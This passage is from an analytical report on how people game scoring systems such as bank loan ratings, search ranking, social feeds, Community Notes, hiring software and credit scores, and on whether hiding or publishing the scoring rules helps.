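On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but it did not lower the officers' sales targets. Applications first rated 12, 13 or 14, which would have passed in December, now failed.

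| First rating | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Officers made the most extra attempts on applications that had only just failed. When the cut-off moved, applications first rated 15 went from one step short of passing to four, and officers made fewer extra attempts on them.

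In May 2009, a loan officer turned a refused application into a booked loan in 13 minutes by changing the customer's figures. The customer wanted to borrow EUR 4,000, and the officer first entered a monthly income of EUR 1,900 and existing debts of EUR 23,000. The rating was 12, so the system refused the loan. The officer raised the income to EUR 1,950, which made no difference, and half a minute later cut the debts to EUR 10,000, which gave a passing rating of 11. The officer then tried debts of EUR 19,000, got a 12 again, went back to EUR 10,000 and booked the loan. Someone correcting a typing error would not have needed to test two different amounts.

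The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so they would have shown an ordinary loan to a customer with debts of EUR 10,000. But one risk-management system stored every attempt. Loan officers generally did not know this, and risk managers had rarely used the system. The first ratings stored there show no detectable break at either cut-off, so officers do not seem to have adjusted the figures until after a refusal. About 16 percent of the applications that failed at first, roughly 5,600, passed on the last attempt.

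### Correction or manipulation

Some of those changes may have been honest corrections, since a customer can remember a savings account or an officer can mistype a salary. Berg and colleagues used later defaults to distinguish corrections from manipulation. If officers had only been correcting errors, borrowers with the same final rating would default equally often whether the officer had made one attempt or five. The table shows the share of borrowers who defaulted within 12 months.

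| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 14, all loans | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Cut-off at 14, final rating 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| Cut-off at 11, all loans | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Cut-off at 11, final rating 10 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Cut-off at 11, final rating 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

The gap was large and statistically significant only for loans that had just passed. After allowing for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts, from 1 to 2.63, raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. That is 12 to 16 percent of the average default rate of 2.5 percent.

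Defaults were more common when officers had reduced the recorded debts or living costs, which they could do by leaving something out, but not when they had added income or assets, for which the bank wanted documents. Defaults were also more common after quick changes than after slow ones.

Some of the harmful changes may have been true corrections. An officer who rechecks the details only after a refusal will find the mistakes that hurt the applicant and miss the ones that helped, so the ratings as a whole become too favourable. This matters for anyone who wants frontline officials to catch errors in a score, because officials who gain from approvals will look only for errors that hurt the applicant. The default figures do not show whether officers checked selectively or invented details, although selective checking is a hard way to explain the customer whose debts fell by EUR 13,000.

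The journal version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' capital) by 1.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the modest rise in defaults reported in 2013. If a bank has 8 euros of its own capital behind every 100 euros of loans, earning 12 cents less on those loans cuts its return on equity by 1.5 points.

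The two versions also describe the officers differently. In the 2013 version, officers who had closed few loans in the previous three months made more attempts, but this pattern disappeared when Berg and colleagues compared each officer's good and bad periods. In the 2020 version, they reported that manipulation was widespread and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. Dismissing a few dishonest individuals would therefore probably not solve the problem.

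### Sending risky mortgages to a second reviewer

Many banks give a second employee the power to refuse a loan. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, measured the effect of this power using 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank. The bank's loan officers earned more when they lent more. Its risk managers had a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. A loan officer could approve safer applications alone but needed a risk manager's consent when the rating was poor or the loan was large relative to the home's value.

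Risk managers never spoke to the borrowers, but they could read the income statements and property appraisals. In one case, a loan officer had a reason to overlook the repairs that an old house clearly needed, but the risk manager refused the loan because nobody had budgeted for the repairs and the buyers could not afford them.

In May 2009 the bank began sending more kinds of application to risk managers. For those kinds, the odds that a borrower would default within two years fell by almost 60 percent compared with other applications. Berg also compared loans that narrowly required review with loans that narrowly avoided it, and found that the default rate fell by about two-thirds from 4.4 percent with review. The 2015 journal version reports a reduction of more than half.

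Loan officers could have distorted the second comparison by altering the data on risky applications to avoid a review. Berg used the officers' first entries to correct for this, and the review's estimated benefit shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The review therefore worked even though some officers tried to avoid it.

The review requirement also reduced lending. The bank granted 28 percent of the applications that needed review and 43 percent of the others. Refusing applicants at random would not have lowered the default rate, so the risk managers must have picked out the worse ones. Whether the bank gained depends on how many of those applicants would have defaulted. Berg estimates 15 percent within two years, but his own method, which doubles an average rate of 5 percent, gives 10 percent. At that rate, with recoveries of about 70 percent, the bank would have lost about 1.5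 percent a year on these loans against a margin of roughly 1 percent, so it still gained slightly by refusing them.

Berg attributes the benefit to the two employees having opposite interests and each arguing one side. The review helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones, so the benefit probably did not come from skill alone. But none of the bank's risk managers earned bonuses for volume, so the study cannot separate the effect of their pay from the effect of a second person reading the documents. A second reviewer may also have side effects. Berg cites research by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers inflated their subjective assessments of borrowers in response to internal controls.

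### Hiding the rule, logging attempts and changing pay

In 2003 Colombia started a second census with a new questionnaire and an unpublished formula. It also restricted interviews and new benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover did not measure the results of these changes, but they cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating the second census. The stronger evidence for secrecy is that the break had appeared earlier, when municipal officials received the formula. This supports keeping a formula from people who control the inputs, but not from auditors.

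The bank's experience shows that keeping a formula secret may achieve little. Its loan officers did not need to know the weights, because the system showed them after each attempt whether the new figures passed. A bank could withhold the rating until the officer has submitted the documents and can no longer change the entries, and send any later correction to someone else. Neither study tested this. The bank did test a stricter cut-off, though not to stop gaming, and officers aimed at the new one.

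Logging takes few resources, and at this bank it revealed manipulation that the official records did not show. But the staff did not know about the log, so it could not deter them, and the study shows only that logging helps to detect manipulation. If the bank announced that it would question repeated attempts, some officers would stop, but others might work out beforehand which false figures to enter the first time. A break at the cut-off would then appear in the first ratings, where Berg and colleagues found none, so the bank would need to keep checking both first ratings and repeated attempts.

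Changing pay has been tested more directly, although the test introduced pay by volume instead of removing it. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a controlled experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers by volume. Those officers made 31 percent more loans, and the default rate rose by 24 percent even though the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper. The bank's model for predicting defaults stopped working. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute this to officers ignoring unfavourable information they had about applicants, not to false entries. That would be harder to catch, since a log of scoring attempts would contain nothing unusual.

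The experiment implies that removing volume bonuses would reduce defaults but also reduce lending somewhat. A bank could instead keep the bonus and take it away when loans go bad. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a scheme of this kind at a large international bank. Officers at risk of losing their bonuses monitored existing borrowers more closely, but they also looked harder for new business, particularly near the end of the month when payment was due. Berg and colleagues ask banks and regulators either to make sure that incentives are not skewed or to have reliable ways of detecting false data. A government cannot stop elected mayors from wanting votes, but it can have someone else process the interviews.

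## Search, feeds, marketplaces and hiring tools that hid or published their scores

A website owner can change a page, see where Google ranks it, and keep adjusting it. Freelancers and people who post on social media can do much the same. They learn about a scoring rule by trial and error, as the European bank's loan officers did, so a platform can't count on secrecy to stop them. A platform also faces far more people who want to beat its rule than a bank branch does, and some of them do it for a living. Companies have published some of these scores and hidden others, but rarely as experiments, so it is often hard to tell what effect publishing or hiding them had.

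### The number on Google's toolbar

Google's early advantage over other search engines came from PageRank, which scores a web page by the links that point to it. In the version its founders published in 1998, a page's score is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* · Σ PR(*q*)/*C*(*q*),

where the sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*, *C*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each page in effect divides its own score among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 40 and 20 links passes on 1.7 to each of them, while a page with a score of 4 and as many links passes on 0.17. A link is a proxy for somebody's good opinion, and the formula makes some people's opinions worth ten times as much as others'.

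In 2000 Google began showing a simplified PageRank, from 0 to 10, in a toolbar for Internet Explorer, as a guide for people browsing the web. According to Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score*, most of them probably never switched it on, but people who worked in search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages ranked higher, became obsessed with it. Some set up networks to sell links. Google penalised one network, SearchKing, which sued and lost because the judge treated search results as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Other people posted links in blog comments and forums. In 2005 Google backed a tag called nofollow, which stops a link from passing credit to the page it points to, but the spam continued.

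Buying a link is a clear case of gaming because it raises a page's score without changing the page. In *Selling links that pass PageRank*, Cutts defended Google's ban on the practice by pointing out that few users would want paid posts to affect search results for a subject as serious as brain tumours.

Google stopped showing PageRank scores in its tools for site owners in 2009 and apparently last updated the toolbar in 2013. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Really Kills Off Toolbar PageRank* (2016) dates the official end of the toolbar scores to 7 March 2016. Search Engine Land's *Google has confirmed it is removing Toolbar PageRank* reported that Google still used PageRank internally. The retrospective predicted that people would keep trading links as long as they knew Google relied on them, though buyers would find it harder to tell what a link was worth.

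That prediction suggests that the display let site owners see which links were worth paying for. They would have wanted links even without the toolbar, because Google had described PageRank in research papers and press releases. It is difficult to say how much gaming the display added, because the case against it rests on the recollections of people in the trade, and Google's growth in the same years would have made links more valuable anyway. The display's removal does not help measure the effect either, because by then the scores were more than two years out of date.

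The display helped very little with oversight. Site owners saw a number out of ten without reasons, so they could not use it to find a mistake. A page with a high score could also rank below one with a low score, because Google used many other signals.

### Google's spam scores in court

The question came up again in an antitrust case against Google. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US government and a group of states then asked the court to make Google share data with competitors, including some of the signals it uses to rank pages.

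In its opinion on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted part of the request.

| Data on each page in Google's index | Ordered? | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, address and duplicates | Yes | Helps rivals find useful pages |
| When Google first saw and last visited it | Yes | Shows how often to revisit it |
| Spam score | Yes | Lets rivals skip worthless pages |
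| Whether it suits mobile devices | Yes | Helps rivals catch up on mobile search |
| Quality measures, which include PageRank | No | Mostly Google's own engineering |
| Popularity | No | Too little evidence on how Google builds it |

Google had objected that rivals could use the ranking signals to copy its search engine. This concern is different from gaming, although both involve someone figuring out how the ranking works. The court did not decide whether the objection was sound for the quality and popularity signals, because it had already refused to order their disclosure on other grounds. It called a similar objection to sharing records of users' searches and clicks overstated. Google's expert had conceded that he was not saying a rival could match Google's quality with that data.

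The argument about gaming became prominent when Google asked the court to suspend the order. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes at length from an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. She was concerned that spammers would get the scores through a leak or a hack at one of the competitors. Spammers often buy or break into legitimate websites and fill them with spam, and the scores would show them which sites Google trusts.

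This is plausible, though the scores would help more in choosing among thousands of obscure sites, since a spammer can guess without them that Google trusts a hospital's website. A more serious danger is that someone with the scores could train a model to predict them from the pages, which are public, and then test new spam on the model before posting it. Google will give each competitor the spam scores only once, so the model would become outdated as Google changed its detector, though perhaps slowly.

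Reid's affidavit also comes from an interested party, and it doesn't estimate how much spam would get through. The court noted that the data it ordered Google to share were comparable to what Google had agreed to give Yahoo Japan in 2010. Google was evidently willing to share such data with a business partner when it chose the partner and the terms.

The court took the risk of misuse seriously when it decided who could receive the data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that competitors must meet security standards, accept regular audits and show that they plan to compete in search. Google wanted them to requalify every year, because a company might win access and then drop its plans. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred audits. The court sided with Google, reasoning that an audit tends to come after the damage. The US District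 Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) also requires a licence that forbids recipients to sell or share the data without permission. These limits are close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend where gaming is a real danger, except that the trusted recipients are rivals rather than an oversight body. They will use the spam score to build their own products and have no duty to check whether Google has scored a page fairly.

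The order may not survive appeal. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government and states did so in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Most of the judgment took effect that month. In May, Judge Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing part because it was still months away and nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms", as quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google could ask again later. Two weeks after the refusal, Google filed a brief challenging both the finding of monopoly and the remedies, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear them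 as soon as 9 December 2026. Reid's prediction will remain untested until competitors have the spam scores.

### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook kept the weights in its news feed secret, and people adapted to them anyway. In 2018 the company changed the feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) described the points system from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" five, and a substantial comment thirty.

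Political parties in Europe noticed that angry posts reached more people, without knowing that a comment counted as much as thirty likes. According to an internal Facebook report, a party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and it attributed the shift to the new algorithm. This is one party's own estimate, but it shows that secrecy achieves little against people who post every day and can count the responses.

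Secrecy worked better against outsiders who might have objected. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same documents, reported that a Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

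Facebook employees who could see the weights found the problem, and fixing it had little downside. But the fix took about three years, and users, researchers and regulators could not press for it because they didn't know a change was needed. A critic of the company selected the documents, so they are less reliable for judging how hard Facebook tried than for establishing what the weights were.

### Twitter's published code

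In March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the code that selects posts for its main feed, along with the weights it uses to score them. A model predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, and the feed multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results.

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| The user likes the post | 0.5 |
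| The user reposts it | 1 |
| The user replies | 13.5 |
| The user replies and the author responds to the reply | 75 |
| The user asks to see less of this, or blocks or mutes the author | −74 |
| The user reports the post | −369 |

A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.05 for the like and 0.27 for the reply, a total of 0.32. If the model also predicts a 0.1 percent chance that the user will report the post, the score falls by 0.369, to −0.049.

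Twitter left out the trained model, the data behind it, and the code that deals with abuse and advertising. Without the model, nobody outside Twitter could compute the probabilities, so an auditor could not work out why a given post had ranked where it did. The published weights were more useful for gaming the feed than for checking it, because anyone could see from them that a user could raise a post's score by provoking replies and answering them, which takes a few seconds each time.

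People could also use the negative weights against others. A 2023 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how groups of accounts could lower someone's standing by jointly blocking, muting and reporting that person, and states that people had done so in March and April that year. But coordinated reporting is much older than the release, and the entry gives no figures. Twitter had also just ended the free data access that researchers would have needed to measure whether gaming rose.

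The release did bring some scrutiny. Readers quickly found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used them only for statistics, and deleted them. But some of the best evidence about the feed came from researchers who did not use the code. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users in February 2023 with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed users more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. The researchers needed access to what people saw, which an organisation can give without revealing any weights.

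Twitter, by then called X, made a different choice in January 2026, when it published the code of a new ranking system built on technology from Musk's AI company. The code listed the responses the model predicts and showed that X combines the predictions in a weighted sum, but omitted the values of the weights. This is the compromise Cofone and Strandburg suggested, with the inputs public and the weights secret. It also discloses more than EU law requires, which is only that platforms set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Withholding the weights makes gaming a little less precise, but anyone who remembers the 2023 figures can still guess that replies count for more than likes.

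### Community Notes

X discloses much more about Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The company publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation and see why a note did or did not appear.

The code is designed to resist gaming by a majority. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explained in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system, it assumes that each rating is roughly

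*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

*μ* is the overall average, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the code infers from past ratings. *i*ₙ measures the note's appeal to people regardless of where they fall on that scale. In the basic version, X shows the note if *i*ₙ reaches 0.40.

In a simplified, invented example, 50 raters on the left and 50 on the right rate a note 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. All raters are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.2. If everyone on the right approves and everyone on the left disapproves, the average rating is 0.5. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ accounts for the split between the sides, *i*ₙ is 0.3, and the note stays hidden. If 70 percent of each side approves, *i*ₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. If 11 of those 70 approvers instead coordinate to vote against the note, the average falls to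 0.59, *i*ₙ falls to 0.39, and the note disappears.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. In their simulations, bad-faith raters making up 5 to 20 percent of all raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also withheld many helpful notes even without an attack. Publishing a false note should be harder than blocking a true one, because a note needs approval from both sides to be published. However, the public data would help an attacker build accounts that appear to belong to the other side.

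The study used simulated raters, so it shows what an organised group could do, not how often one has done it. It also doesn't show that secrecy would be safer. A group doesn't need to read any code to work out that it should vote against a note it wants to bury. But the researchers needed the code to measure how few votes would be enough, and X can use their result to change the threshold or discount suspicious accounts.

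### A freelance platform that hid its criteria

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied an online marketplace for freelance work for more than three years through interviews, documents and his own account as a registered user. Clients' public ratings of freelancers had become so inflated that they no longer distinguished good workers from mediocre ones, so the platform introduced a new score to spread the freelancers out. Both freelancers and clients could see the score, but freelancers could not see what went into it or how much each factor counted.

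Freelancers still tried to score well, since their income depended on it, but they couldn't tell how. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform to avoid risking a drop. Their response depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped.

The change may have succeeded by the platform's own standard, because inflated ratings are useless to clients. But hiding the criteria discouraged improvement as well as gaming. A freelancer whose score falls because she delivered late can fix the problem only if she knows the cause. If she guesses wrong, she may give up work that she does well. Ghalme and colleagues call this kind of loss the price of opacity, although their measure counts only the decision-maker's errors, not the worker's anxiety and lost income.

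Rahman's interviews are good evidence of how workers understood their position, but they do not show whether the new score picked out better freelancers than the old one, or how much gaming it prevented. The platform made the score secret and harsher at the same time, so the interviews also cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A platform could test the effect of secrecy by telling some freelancers the main reasons for a change in their score and comparing their later work with that of the rest.

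The campaign group Privacy International goes further in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, asking companies to keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. The register would list the source of each input and its importance, which could be as simple as high, medium or low. With these rough labels, Rahman's freelancers would have known what to work on but not how many points each change was worth.

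### Paying for help with a score

A company that keeps its scoring rule secret may be able to sell advice to people who cannot find out how to raise their scores. Sax and Wang (2025) call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service" in *From threat to opportunity*. They point out that technology companies often cite the danger of gaming when they resist disclosure, while some services now sell customers a partial view of the rule as a premium feature.

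Their main example is the FICO credit score. Through a service called myFICO, a consumer can buy a report based on one credit bureau's file for $19.95, or on all three bureaus' files for $59.85. The report rates the customer on each of the score's five parts, including payment history (35 percent of the score) and amounts owed (30 percent). A simulator estimates how each of 24 scenarios, such as asking for a higher credit limit, would change the customer's score.

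The second example is Concierge, a service that the dating app Tinder announced in 2020 but never launched in its original form. For $20 to $50 a month, staff would have helped users build a better-performing profile. Sax and Wang include it as a sign of what platforms are considering, and note that it resurfaced in 2023 as part of a trial package costing $500 a month.

They see several dangers in selling explanations. A company that does so earns more if its system stays confusing. Customers who can pay get an advantage over those who can't, which matters more in mortgage lending than in dating. And people may come to think of transparency as a product instead of something they are owed.

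The first of these is the most relevant to the case for secrecy, because it gives companies a motive unrelated to accuracy for hiding a rule. FICO is not necessarily selling ways to game its score, though. Sax and Wang define gaming broadly, as strategic attempts to get a better outcome than the system's designers intended, but much of what a FICO report encourages is paying on time and owing less, which are improvements of the kind Homonoff and colleagues observed in student-loan borrowers. The simulator is more doubtful, because a customer who learns that a higher credit limit would help can ask for one and look less indebted without repaying anything.

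A company that sells such a tool has presumably concluded that the information the tool reveals does little harm to the company's score. A regulator could reasonably ask why the same information would be dangerous if everyone had it for free. The company might answer that few people buy the report and that widespread use would do more damage. It could support this with data on how often customers who used the simulator later defaulted.

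### The same CV, scored twice

Hiring software combines the problems of the earlier cases, because the applicant usually sees nothing and the recruiter sees a number with little explanation. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two hiring products, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well a candidate's CV matches a job.

The testers created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten identical candidates, and had each candidate apply for one of the jobs. They then sent all ten candidates to a single advertisement, and repeated both tests for a legal officer. Identical CVs got different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate would be interviewed or rejected.

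Next they asked ChatGPT to write a CV using the language of the job description and submitted the result unedited. Unlike the human-written CV, it did not name the candidate's university or any company she had worked for. Both platforms scored it higher than the human-written CV.

This does not prove that AI writing in itself raises the score. The generated CV borrowed its wording from the advertisement, and a person who copied the same phrases by hand might have done equally well. The distinction hardly matters to an employer, since the advertisement is public and applicants can copy it for free either way. They could game the score without knowing how it was calculated, and the vaguer CV scored higher although it told the employer less about the candidate.

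An erratic score does not protect an employer from gaming. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and the same CV gets anything from 60 to 80, with each score equally likely. The candidate passes half the time. If copying phrases from the job advertisement adds 5 points, she passes three times out of four. Randomness of the kind Podimata describes deters gaming only if raising the score takes substantial effort, and pasting in a few phrases takes almost none. The noise also turns away good candidates by chance.

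The tests were small, covering two products, two kinds of job and a handful of CVs, and Manatal describes its AI features as unfinished and subject to change. The tests show that the inconsistency existed in early 2026, but not how common it is among hiring tools. Neither the applicant nor the recruiter would have noticed it in ordinary use, even if they had seen the score, because each candidate normally applies once and gets one score. Privacy International found the fault by submitting the same CV repeatedly. An employer could do the same before buying the software, without access to the model's weights.

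## Credit bureaus and the published German score

For decades, most borrowers could not see their own credit scores. Fair, Isaac, the American company now called FICO, began selling scoring systems to lenders in the 1950s and launched a general score based on credit-bureau files in 1989. Lenders paid for the scores, so the company had little reason to show them to borrowers. Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act had let Americans learn what was in their bureau files, but in 1996 Congress specified that bureaus did not have to reveal scores. Defenders of secrecy argued that a bare number would confuse people and that borrowers who understood the formula would manipulate their scores.

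Borrowers later won access to their credit scores, but not to the formula. In 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing customers their FICO scores, until a credit bureau stopped supplying them. California soon required mortgage lenders to disclose scores, FICO began selling them to the public in 2001, and a 2003 federal law gave consumers the right to obtain a score and the main factors behind it. Letting borrowers see their scores seems to do lenders little harm. When Homonoff and colleagues prompted student-loan borrowers to look at theirs, the borrowers made fewer late payments.

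### Renting a stranger's credit history

Keeping the formula secret did not prevent gaming. An American cardholder can add an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt, and the account's history then appears in that person's credit file too. Most authorised users are spouses or children. Builder's *Credit Piggybacking Fraud* describes companies that charge a fee to add a stranger to a cardholder's account. After a few weeks, the stranger's file contains years of someone else's on-time payments.

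Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, traced the loophole to a rule against discrimination. The Federal Reserve requires lenders to consider cards that married couples share, so that both partners build a credit record. But lenders generally reported all authorised users to the bureaus without identifying which were spouses, so a scoring model could not distinguish a spouse from someone who had paid to be added to the card.

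Avery and colleagues simulated the effect on a Federal Reserve score that runs to 100. The gain peaked at about 12.7 points for starting scores near 43, exceeded 10 points for all starting scores between about 37 and 61, and disappeared at around 94. They concluded that the practice could materially improve scores, especially for people with few accounts or short histories.

The simulation does not show whether people who rent a history default more often than their new scores imply. The closest evidence concerns young adults whose relatives added them to a card. Money (2026) reported that researchers from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, using credit records spanning 16 years, found that these young adults had scores about 30 points higher than others their age and were 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points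 more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score without such help. For those who had received the longest histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Parents may add a child for convenience and not to mislead anyone, but the lender still sees a score that is too high.

In 2007 FICO announced that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised users. That would have stopped the renting but also excluded the records of real spouses. Avery and colleagues found that dropping these accounts would change most scores little but might make the scores less predictive. This is compatible with the study of young adults, because a parent's account can reveal something about a young borrower and still count for too much. In 2008 FICO reversed this decision, saying it had found a way to keep genuine authorised users and screen out the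 rented ones.

FICO did not disclose how the filter works. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for the whole formula, because a seller who knew what the filter looks for could arrange accounts to avoid it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how many genuine relatives the filter rejects. The change also did not reach every lender, because most American mortgage lenders kept using older versions of the score for years. Kratovil's *Mitigating the challenges of 'piggybacking'* reports that professional-looking websites openly sell places on other people's accounts, and that buying one is not technically illegal. Those sales do not prove that the filter fails, because the customers can't see the formula either and some may be paying for nothing.

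Customers in this trade needed to know only that an old account with a good payment record helps, which FICO itself tells the public. They didn't need to know any weights. The weakness was an input that credited one person with another's conduct.

### Three rulings on what a bureau must explain

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people and supplies some 11,000 businesses, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026). In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a claim by a woman who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. She had at first failed to get finance for a car because of a mistaken SCHUFA report. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it stored and used, but could withhold the weights and the comparison groups as trade secrets.

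That reason concerns competitors, not gaming, but either way the woman could not recompute her score. The financial regulator, BaFin, did not recompute it for her. Its *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) explains that BaFin neither supervises credit bureaus nor monitors their calculations.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of another applicant refused a bank loan. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Had the court ruled differently, the applicant might have had no explanation from anyone, because the bank does not know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau would say it had made no decision. Huertas explains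 in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that people subject to such a decision must be able to contest it and have a human review it.

The same court went further on 27 February 2025, in a case against the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the bureau could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

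If a bureau claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests case by case. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets in advance.

The court's example of a good explanation is also close to what a manipulator would want. The applicant with the missed payment and the email address that didn't contain her name would learn that removing either would have brought her below the lender's cut-off. The judgment covers trade secrets but not gaming, so a lender worried about manipulation would probably have to raise that concern in a trade-secret claim.

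### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA began explaining its scores before these rulings. In October 2022 it launched an online simulator. The simulator covered seven of the 17 inputs to SCHUFA's score for banks, according to The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022). Basic Thinking (2022) pointed out that the formula remained secret.

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve criteria in place of about 250 data points. SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 and promises that individuals and companies will see the same number. It also publishes the points for each criterion, which it says lets people calculate the score themselves without statistical expertise. SCHUFA calls this voluntary, though Huertas notes that commentators think the court rulings had made greater openness unavoidable. Publishing every weight goes beyond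 what the rulings require.

In an invented example, a woman moved house nine months ago, has never missed a payment, has no loans, and applied for one new bank account in the past year. The points below come from SCHUFA's published rules, some as Jäger lists them.

| Criterion | Her situation | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 10 years | 49 | 69 |
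| Oldest credit card | 5 years | 59 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 9 months | 6 | 94 |
| Newest credit line | None | 36 | 36 |
| Account and card applications in the past year | One | 82 | 117 |
| Credit checks by shops, phone companies and others in the past year | Two | 71 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | None | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 61 |
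| Record of instalment loans | No loan | 9 | 19 |
| Property loan or guarantee | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | | **741** | **999** |

The top class starts at 776, according to Expatica, so she misses it by 35 points. She can see from the table that she lost those 35 points for her one account application. If nothing else changes, she will reach 776 once the application is a year old.

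The table also makes some errors easier to find. Suppose SCHUFA has confused her with someone who settled an unpaid bill two years ago. She would get 152 points instead of 264, which would bring her total to 629. She would see which criterion was wrong and how many points she had lost. Under the 2014 ruling she could have seen the false entry but not its effect on her score. If the other person's bill were still unpaid, SCHUFA would not calculate a score for her and would just tell companies about the default.

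Publishing a rule does not guarantee that people understand it. Huertas, writing for financial firms, lists the consumer's age among the score's twelve criteria, while Jäger reports SCHUFA's assurance that age does not affect the score.

### Which points people could gain without becoming safer borrowers

Cofone and Strandburg advise against publishing the weights when people can easily change the inputs. The risk depends on how many of the 999 points someone could gain without becoming more likely to repay.

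| Ways to change the input | Criteria | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Timing applications or paying differently | Account and card applications; other credit checks; newest credit line; identity check | 290 |
| Rearranging debts or involving someone else | The three instalment-loan criteria; property loan or guarantee | 201 |
| Mostly by waiting | Oldest bank contract; oldest card; time at address | 244 |
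| Hardly any | Payment defaults | 264 |

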